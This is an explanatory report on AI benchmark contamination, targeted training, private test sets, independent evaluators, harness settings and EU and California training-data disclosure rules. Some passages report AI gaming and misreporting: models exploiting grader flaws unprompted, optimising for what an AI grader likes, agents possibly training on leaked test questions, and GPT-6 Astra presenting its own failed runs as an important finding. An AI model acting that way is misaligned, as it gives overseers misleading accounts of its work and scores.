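François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each task shows several pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed shape. The model must apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right.

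The original version of ARC-AGI has four sets of tasks. Anyone can download the 400 training tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. A semi-private set of 100 is for testing commercial models. These run on their developers' servers, so the organisers have to send the tasks there. A private set of 100 is for a contest in which entries run without internet access. *Closed AI math benchmark*, a page on the programmer Ciro Santilli's website, calls this kind of arrangement perhaps ideal, because researchers can check their own work on the public tasks and the organisers can check untrusted claims on the hidden ones.

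OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, from earlier that year, had scored about 5%. Chollet disclosed in his announcement that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks, and the accompanying chart labelled the model "tuned". He added that the organisers had not tested a version without this training, so they did not know how much it had helped.

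OpenAI had followed the benchmark's rules. The training set exists for training, and contest entrants use it too. Memorised solutions would be of little use on the semi-private tasks, which have different puzzle rules. OpenAI had targeted the benchmark without contaminating the test, as it did when it used GSM8K's practice problems to train GPT-4.

The critics' complaint about the comparison was reasonable, because ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how well a system copes with something new, and most people can solve many of the tasks without practising on 300 others first. The practice may have taught o3 which kinds of rule the designers like, such as symmetry, counting and filling shapes. Other models on the chart had not necessarily had the same preparation, so some of o3's lead could have come from familiarity with the format. Testing o3 without the practice, or giving the other models the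 same practice, as in tune-before-test, would show whether it did.

Neither comparison is available. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI tasks. The released model scored 53% on the semi-private set at its medium setting, about 23 points below the earlier version. But it was a different model from the earlier one and used less computation, so the drop doesn't show how much training on the tasks had helped.

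Comparing the public and semi-private scores does not help much either. The tuned o3 scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks, seven points more than on the semi-private ones. With 100 semi-private tasks, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the organisers had not matched the two sets closely for difficulty.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, addresses the second problem. Its public, semi-private and private evaluation sets have 120 tasks each, and the organisers tested tasks on more than 400 people to make the sets about equally hard. It still comes with a large public training set, so practice remains legitimate. The new version also replaced hidden tasks that had been in use since 2020. The organisers estimated that contestants had by then received about 10,000 scores on the old private set, and contestants can learn a little from each score about which approaches work on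 the hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-3, which the organisers previewed in July 2025, replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. This makes earlier practice less useful, at least until developers build similar games for training.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that private benchmarks remain useful for longer. They might be expected to, if hiding the questions makes a benchmark harder to train for. The study covered 60 text benchmarks, including FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, most of them taken from the reports in which major developers present their models. In the paper, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart.

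They measured this from the five best scores on each benchmark. If s₁ is the highest score, s₅ the fifth-highest and n the number of questions, then

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

is their estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores, and

saturation index = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]² ).

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, for example, the five best scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The estimated uncertainty is 3.4 points, so the one-point difference means little and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and older ones were somewhat more saturated. Whether a benchmark was public or private made no reliable difference.

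The count of 29 depends heavily on a choice in the formula. The usual calculation divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. The 500 questions of MATH-500 therefore count as about 22. With the usual calculation, the uncertainty would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the switch to the usual calculation, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order changed little.

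A bigger weakness for judging secrecy is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the 60 were saturated. If private benchmarks saturate just as often, there is a one in 16 chance that none of the four would be saturated. On a simple count, even that result would have been weak evidence in favour of secrecy. The study fails to find a benefit, but this does not show that there is none. It also measures how close together the top scores are at one time, not how fast each benchmark became saturated.

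Saturation is also a poor measure of whether keeping the questions private works. Privacy should make a high score more trustworthy, but it can't stop models from getting better. If five companies all build models that can do the mathematics, their scores will bunch together on a private test too.

At most, the result suggests that exposure to test questions matters little for the strongest models. In the GSM1k study, many models did worse on the new problems, but the leading ones showed little drop. The saturation index considers only the top five models, so leaked questions could inflate the scores of many weaker ones without changing it.

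Another possible explanation is that developers train for the type of task in a benchmark, which they can do without seeing its questions. Akhtar and colleagues tend to favour this explanation, arguing that secrecy helps little once people know what a test is like, but they acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause. Results from LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, are consistent with it. The five best models scored within 1.1 points of one another at about 79%, well below a perfect score, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain this because the questions keep changing. But five equally capable models would also score about the same, whether or not anyone had trained for LiveBench.

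The second reading seems more likely than the first to be partly true, because much of the newer models' lead disappeared under tune-before-test. An evaluator could check it by adding hidden tasks of an unannounced kind.

### Hiding the questions, publishing the design

An evaluator can keep some parts of a test private and disclose others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes three things an evaluator can hide: the ability the test is meant to measure, the range of questions that could come up, and the particular questions drawn from that range.

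Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answer key and scoring rules. They would make its design public by publishing a statement of what the benchmark measures and evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

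They compare this ideal with four AI evaluations. HELM publishes nearly everything, which lets anyone check the results but also lets developers train on the questions. NIST, an American government institute with no product to sell, keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret and publishes detailed reports. Scale AI also keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards private, but it sells training data to developers, so its customers might get practice material that resembles the test even if no question leaks. Chatbot Arena's questions change constantly, but its scoring method is fixed and public, so developers can optimize for it.

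Truong and colleagues are less clear about scoring. They list the scoring rules among the things to hide, but elsewhere they say that a public design should explain how scores are derived. Publishing the rules seems better in most cases, because a reader who doesn't know how a leaderboard combines its tests can't tell whether first place reflects broad ability or a few unusual results.

Their proposal also would not have been enough to prevent the FrontierMath dispute. Epoch kept the questions from the public and described what the benchmark measured, but it did not disclose that one of the companies it was testing had most of the answers. A public design needs to include who paid for the questions, who holds them and what those people have promised.

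In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues use a mathematical model to study whether secrecy can encourage developers to train more broadly. They assume that the evaluator knows only some of the abilities that matter to society, while the developer may know others. The developer does best by training for the evaluator's fixed list of tasks if that list is published, even if no question leaks. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up.

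The benefit fades as the developer sees more of the hidden tasks. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss to society from narrow training is at most

4B × m / (m + F),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, m is the number of task observations the developer has collected, and F is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed in each round, the limit after five rounds is 4B × 40/440, or about 0.36B. After 17 rounds it exceeds B, which is as bad as the loss could ever be, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. The evaluator can slow this down by revealing fewer tasks, at the price of noisier scores, or counter it by adding tasks for abilities it had overlooked. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, the loss kept growing without such updates but peaked and then declined with them.

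This is theory and simulation, so it does not show how real companies behave. But it suggests why keeping questions private might do little to prevent targeting. A "task" in this model is closer to a kind of problem than a single question. ARC-AGI's particular puzzles are hidden, but its coloured-grid format is public, so a developer knows what to practise. The two proposals work together best when the published design describes a broad ability and the hidden tasks test it in many ways.

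### Errors and trust

The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argue that never making a benchmark public makes contamination "impossible by design". That is true only if no AI developer gets the questions. A developer could get them by funding the benchmark or, as the next section explains, when its closed model is tested.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared on 12 June, 19 months after the original announcement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Scores rose across the board, so the old version had understated what models could do. Readers could not have found most of these errors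 because Epoch had published only a dozen problems. Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders check it for errors, though some may remain, as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified show.

The errors can also help check whether OpenAI's models memorised the solutions. A model that had memorised them would sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, and would lose those points once Epoch corrected the key. Epoch says the ranking of models stayed similar after the correction, which is mild evidence against memorising on a large scale. Publishing each model's results on the corrected problems, from before and after the correction, would allow a much stronger test.

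For some kinds of mathematics, an evaluator can use unsolved problems instead of keeping answers secret. On 1 September 2026 Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The questions are public, but there was no solution for a developer to obtain, and a computer can check proofs written in the formal language Lean. Epoch AI (2026) gives a model one attempt at each problem and stops it after three days or $300 of spending. By Epoch's count, 17 of the problems now have solutions. As of 29 October, every model it had tested had a published training cutoff earlier than the first solution. Later models may learn the solutions from the web, so Epoch will need new unsolved problems to keep the test free of leaked answers.

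## Evaluators who run the tests themselves

Private questions protect a benchmark only if someone other than the developer runs the test. NIST, the American standards institute, has tested face recognition this way since at least 2006. Companies send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen and publishes the error rates. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother, who helps run the tests, called unseen images the "gold standard" because they reduce "the opportunities to cheat".

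*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out NIST's rules for testing face recognition programs. A company submits a finished program, which NIST runs on its own computers. NIST provides no training images and forbids the program to adapt to the test photographs. The program may use only main memory, and if it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of the company's tests and deletes its reports. Before the real test, NIST runs the program on a few sample images to check that it gives the same output as on the company's machines, so a faulty installation can't lower the score.

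NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) still limits each company to one program every four months, partly to slow down developers who would tune their programs to the hidden photographs. Meta appears to have tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in three months. Under NIST's limit, that would have taken more than eight years.

Like other held-out sets, the hidden photographs do little to prevent targeting. Grother and colleagues direct developers to public collections of mugshots and press photographs, and a company can train on as many as it likes. This is training on the test task, but it seems harmless here because police forces and border agencies want software that is good at such photographs. The rules also leave a smaller gap, since NIST checks the program against the developer's own copy, which may differ from the version customers buy.

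### When the questions have to travel

NIST's method depends on companies handing over their programs. AI companies usually keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through their own servers, so evaluators have to send their questions to those servers. Truong and colleagues point out that every request contains the full text of a question, which the developer can record. Holding back the answers is only a partial defence, as with FrontierMath. Questions can also reach the training data by accident, if a company stores requests to investigate faults and someone later adds them to a training set.

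The simplest remedy is a retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the questions after answering them and not to train on them. But an evaluator can't see whether the developer keeps this promise. In the earlier inequality, a written agreement raises L, the developer's loss if caught, but has little effect on p, the chance of being caught.

A secure enclave depends less on trust. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts the data it works on, so even the machine's owner can't read it, and issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The developer loads the encrypted model. The evaluator checks the statement, sends encrypted questions, and lets only the scores out. Neither side sees the other's secrets, though both must trust the hardware maker. Enclaves suit questions with short answers better than tasks in which a model browses the web or uses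 outside tools, because each connection could leak the questions.

Evaluators can also avoid reusing questions. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that generate new questions from templates for each test, and consider this especially useful for commercial models. A developer's model won't be tested on a recorded question again, but the question may reveal the template. If the pencil question reappears with crayons and different numbers, a developer that has seen one version can train its model for all of them.

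Single-use questions also make comparisons noisier. Suppose two models would each answer 75% of all possible questions correctly, and each gets its own random set of 100. Their scores will typically differ by about six points by chance. If both answered the same 100 questions, the gap would typically be smaller, because a hard set would lower both scores.

### Why honest scores differ

Even if no question leaks, a developer and an outside evaluator often get different scores for the same model. On tasks with many steps, such as those in SWE-bench Pro, the score depends on the harness (the software around the model), the effort setting (how much the model reasons before acting), and how many attempts count.

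Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models within a week at the start of September 2026. Marie (2026) compared their announcements in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the companies reported 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These scores did not come from a single experiment. Google and Meta said they had taken many of their rivals' results from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. Marie doesn't object to this if the conditions match, but he complains that a company may search for the best configuration for its own new model and compare the result with an older score that a rival got with less effort.

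Scores for the same model also varied between announcements. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 scored higher in both announcements, but a reader who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would conclude that Sol was far better.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games with undisclosed rules, show how much one setting can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

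The adapter run scored higher and cost less than the standard run, at $18,817 against $26,098. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the effort settings also differed, with the standard run at maximum effort and the adapter run at high effort. That difference can't explain the higher score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, so remembering its earlier work evidently helped the model more than thinking for longer.

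OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. The company has a good argument that if customers can turn these features on, a test without them understates what the product can do. But a customer choosing between companies also wants to compare models under the same conditions, and the standard harness is better for that. Choosing settings to raise a benchmark score is a mild form of targeting, and is harmless if customers get the same settings and the developer discloses them.

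The confusion arose because people compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits its own launch coverage did so without a caveat. The apparent improvement was 92 points, but 37 of those came from changing the setup. Under the standard harness, the improvement was 55 points, which is still enormous.

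The number of attempts can matter almost as much. Willison noted that Astra's 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions, counted success "within four attempts". If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

If p is 0.70, this comes to 99.2%, so Astra's average on a single attempt could have been as low as 70%, though it may well have been much higher. The figure for four attempts may be the relevant one for a customer who can check the answers and try again, but it isn't for a customer who can't tell which answers are right.

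A model may also inflate its score by exploiting a flaw in a grader without being prompted to. NIST warns that this can penalise models that keep to the intent of a task.

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

An evaluator can also test models on its own work instead of the usual benchmarks. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and that only 100% would make it safe to hand over the task. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

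In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, yet the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

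Several explanations fit this pattern equally well. One is that OpenAI trained for the benchmarks in the index more than Anthropic did. Such training would raise a model's index score but do little for its ability to plan Epoch's next project.

Two models can have the same overall score but different strengths. Lee breaks down the index for the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch's office work calls for little advanced mathematics, so a model that ranks where it does because of mathematics would do worse there than its index score suggests, even if nobody had trained it for a test.

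The earlier round's results also fit poorly with the idea that OpenAI has long targeted benchmarks. In that round, held in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%, although Astra was two points ahead on the index. Between the two rounds, Fable's score rose by 17 points and Astra's did not change. Targeting could explain this only if something changed within a single update. It is at least as likely that Anthropic made its model better at office work.

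The models rank in the opposite order on another new test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November with 206 tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. If Astra were strong mostly because of practice for familiar benchmarks, it should have done poorly on a test only weeks old. GDPx covers more science than Epoch's tasks do, so the models' different strengths could explain both results.

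Epoch's tasks also reward working out what the user wanted, which benchmarks seldom measure. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If Mowshowitz is right, the cause may be how OpenAI scores its models during training, which could hurt ordinary work even if no one was targeting a particular benchmark.

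The size of the gap is uncertain too. October's average covered five categories of work. If November's also covered five, weighted equally, a difference of about 43 points in just two categories would produce the whole gap. To test for targeting, Epoch would have to write new equivalents of the tasks in its index and see whether Astra's scores fell further than Fable's.

### GLM-5.2 and the record of a run

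GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with public weights in June 2026, also drew suspicion of benchmaxxing. The post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* observed that it did better on traditional benchmarks that a developer might target than on tests that are harder to target. The author considered the pattern "somewhat benchmaxxed, but not excessively".

One of the most surprising results in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* came from PostTrainBench, which asks a model, working as an agent, to fine-tune four other language models and then tests those on seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 34.1% and Claude Fable 5 30.7%. Few people expected an open model to beat Fable 5 on any benchmark, though GLM-5.2's 0.2-point lead over Opus means little.

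In PostTrainBench, the agent's job is to raise the benchmark scores of four models. The easiest way is to find the test questions and train the models on them. That would be contamination, but the agent would have caused it during the test. Its developer might have had no part in it, and the final score would not show whether it did.

A transcript, the full record of what the agent did, can settle the question. It lists the files the agent downloaded, the training examples it wrote and the commands it ran. If the transcripts are public, critics who allege cheating can be asked to identify the step where it happened, and developers can use them to show that their agent worked honestly, which they can't do with a score alone. Readers can also judge borderline cases for themselves, such as an agent that wrote practice questions very close to the test.

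But a clean transcript is evidence only about the run it records. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 on thousands of attempts at fine-tuning small models before release, and the transcripts would not show it. Publishing transcripts is also awkward for a private benchmark, because they usually contain the questions.

Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, outsiders can test it on their own machines without sending Z.ai any questions, much as NIST tests face recognition. In July, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. This is a good result, but more modest than first place over Fable 5 would suggest. It is consistent with mild benchmaxxing, and equally with GLM-5.2 being especially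 good at training other models.

### Who pays, and who opens the door

Congress funds NIST, so the institute is independent of the companies it tests, but not of politics. Its page on the face tests has carried a notice that most of the website was not being updated because its funding had lapsed. A government evaluator may also be less neutral between countries than between companies. CAISI is an American agency and GLM-5.2 is a Chinese competitor to American models, so CAISI's verdict would be more convincing if an evaluator in another country had reached it too. The model's weights are public, so anyone can test it.

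Private evaluators need funding. Some of it comes from developers, as when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and some from governments. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that the institute funded an Epoch study of how researchers expect AI to automate their field. Truong and colleagues worry most about organisations that build a benchmark, run it, and also sell access or advice to the companies whose models it tests. These organisations may favour paying clients, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing tasks that those clients' models do well.

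Testing is expensive. Running ten models through ARC-AGI-3 once would cost about $260,000 at the price of GPT-6 Astra's standard run, and running each with a second harness could nearly double that. Epoch's office tasks also require human graders. An evaluator without a sponsor may have to test fewer models or use only one configuration, which leads to unfair comparisons.

Access puts subtler pressure on evaluators than money does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to everyone else over the following days. An evaluator that wants to publish results at launch, when most people are paying attention, needs the developer's permission to start early, and if it expects to ask again, it has a reason to be lenient. It can avoid this pressure by waiting and buying access as an ordinary customer, which also means it tests the model customers get. But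 by then the developer's own figures have been in the headlines for days.

Evaluators also gain publicity from record scores. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quotes praise from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize. ARC Prize still published the 62.7% beside the 99.9%, which is the best evidence that publicity did not determine what it reported.

NIST publishes a report whenever a program completes a test, so a company can't see the result before deciding whether to make it public. The same rule would help in AI testing, no matter who pays. An evaluator could agree to these terms before testing begins, and state with each score who paid for the run, who chose the settings and whether the developer saw the questions.

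## Reporting rules: what developers must or could publish about training data

An evaluator can publish who paid for a test and who chose the settings, but it usually can't find out how the developer trained the model. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some of that information. Both sets of rules deal mainly with copyright and personal data, but they could still expose training for a benchmark if a developer had to disclose it to complete the required documents truthfully.

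A hypothetical developer wants a higher score on SWE-bench Pro. It pays a vendor for 50,000 programming tasks that imitate those in the benchmark, generates another 200,000 with its own models, and trains on all of them. This training targets the benchmark but isn't contamination, because no task copies a test question.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, whether open-weight or closed, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. It must cover every stage of training, including post-training, but the required level of detail depends on the data's source.

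A developer must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium, such as text. If the public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is 300 billion. At 200 tokens each, GSM8K's 8,500 problems come to about 1.7 million tokens, so the threshold is roughly 180,000 times the size of the benchmark. For websites it crawled itself, the developer must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. GitHub would probably be on that list for any coding model, whether or not the developer had collected benchmark files there.

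The rules for bought and generated data are looser. A developer must name a private dataset from a third party only if the dataset is already publicly known, and can otherwise describe its content in general terms. For synthetic data, the developer must name the models that produced it if they are on the market, but need not explain what the data was for. The hypothetical developer could truthfully report private datasets of English text and source code, plus synthetic data from its own models, without mentioning SWE-bench Pro.

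The Commission left out such details to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". For the same reason, developers don't have to publish how much of the data came from each source. The notice lists researchers who study a model's limitations among the summary's intended readers. But the section on data processing covers only copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, with no field for decontamination. A developer could describe its search for test questions in one of the optional comment boxes.

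OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model went on the European market. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, and adds that specialised models may have produced examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding, safety and "evaluation". OpenAI does not explain "evaluation", which could mean practice for benchmarks or data for training models to grade other models' answers. OpenAI and its vendors also created data to help its models "improve on a wide variety of tasks", but the only example it gives is professional office work. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the comment boxes for synthetic and vendor-made data.

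The template requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI describes types of website without naming any. This appears to fall short of the requirement, although the Commission's notice also refers to a summary in narrative form.

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Under the timetable in the notice, the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July 2026. Developers are supposed to publish by the day a model goes on the market, but both summaries are marked as first versions, and GPT-5.2 was by then more than six months old. The approaching start of enforcement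 may explain the timing.

Fines may make developers file on time, but they won't make the summaries more useful for judging benchmark scores. The AI Office can check whether a developer completed the template correctly and order corrections, but according to the notice, it will not check whether particular content was in the training data.

### What European regulators can see in private

Regulators can obtain more information than the public can. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Companies that build products on a model receive some of the answers on the form, and the AI Office and national authorities can request others, which they must keep confidential.

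The developer has about 400 words to describe its training process, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", another 200 to explain its main design choices, and 300 to describe how it obtained its training, testing and validation data. A developer that had bought tasks to raise its SWE-bench Pro score could say so here, but a general description is enough. The Commission's sample answer mentions only aims such as making the model more useful to people. The form has no field for benchmark scores or for test questions found in the training data, so the developer could leave out the benchmark's name without lying.

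The description of what the model is optimised for also goes only to regulators. Companies that build on the model don't receive it, although they are probably among those most likely to compare models by benchmark score.

The code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, does address contamination. In it, the European Commission (2025) lists "preventing use of test data in training" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, and mentions respecting canary strings. The guidance applies to evaluations of systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security. Developers must keep a detailed description of these evaluations for the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

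Leaked questions would usually make a model look more capable on such a test, and so more dangerous. A developer therefore has less reason to inflate these scores than the coding and mathematics scores in its launch announcement. The chapter covers those coding and mathematics scores only if they form part of a risk assessment.

### California's training data law

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems, free or paid, released to Californians since 2022. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text, which requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets and lists 12 topics. Most cover matters such as copyright, personal information and collection dates. The topics most relevant to benchmarks are the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose,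 whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The developer may explain why it needed synthetic data but doesn't have to.

An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Under it, the hypothetical developer would have had to describe the vendor's 50,000 tasks separately, though perhaps without naming the benchmark. Legislators replaced that requirement with the "high-level summary". Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor protects trade secrets. A developer can protect its secrets by keeping the summary vague.

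OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. The sources are public data, data from partners, contributions from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it processes its datasets with "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. That description could cover either removing test questions from the data or rewording them for models to train on.

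Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) addresses the topics one by one, but describes its sources almost as broadly. The company says it trained on public, licensed and proprietary datasets, including some it had commissioned and some that were synthetic. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to model their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

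xAI, the company behind Grok, has challenged even these requirements. It sued California days before the law took effect, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. The law firm Jones Walker stressed that the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

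Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force. California argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The answer could affect any future law on benchmarks, because a duty to report practice tasks would require much more detail than AB 2013 does.

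AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcing it. Laws against unfair or deceptive business practices might also apply to a misleading benchmark claim in an advertisement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly misleading the public, but *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the attorney general's office, describes an allegation about missing safeguards and monitoring rather than benchmark scores.

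A case about a benchmark would be hard to bring if the developer had measured the score accurately. The state would have to argue that the developer misled customers by not disclosing how it had prepared the model. Meta said that Llama 4's Arena score came from an "experimental chat version", so a case about that score would probably depend on whether an ordinary reader would have understood the phrase.

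### What developers report voluntarily

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that whenever a developer publishes a score on a public benchmark, it should either release its training data or report how much of the benchmark's test data it contained. They compare this to statisticians publishing a confidence interval with an estimate. The developer would choose its own method of searching for overlap, and would need to cover only the benchmarks for which it publishes scores.

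Researchers examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine models came with enough information. Four of these had open training data. The developers of the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer, which sells AI to businesses) had published an analysis or described their filtering. Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers found no analysis for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek's model.

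Zhang and colleagues checked whether an analysis existed but did not assess its quality. They counted GPT-4 among the nine, but also cite it as an example of a misleading claim. OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An outside test then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tested and none of the more recent ones. A published overlap figure can be wrong, but it gives outsiders a specific claim to check.

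Such reports would also fail to expose the hypothetical developer, because it could search its 250,000 practice tasks for SWE-bench Pro questions and truthfully report no overlap.

Developers' reporting may have worsened since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions, since 55 were new and the researchers had made several of the old ones stricter.

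None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap for its leading model, though OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer were judged to have done so for older models in 2024. Even IBM, which scored 95 overall and earned every available point for its training data, failed on this point. The two studies may have applied different standards, so the four companies may not have stopped reporting, but the results suggest that the practice had not spread.

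Another question in the index gives a point to companies that list the capabilities or tasks they specifically optimised for in post-training. This is close to what a reader would need to know, but a company could list "software engineering" without mentioning SWE-bench. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each earned only one of the four points for capabilities, a group that includes this question and the one on overlap.

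The index covers models from the first half of 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, has published more since. Its statements about leaks of CharXiv Reasoning and MMMU-Pro, described earlier, are close to what Zhang and colleagues had asked for. The statements cover contamination, but not any practice tasks that Anthropic built or bought.

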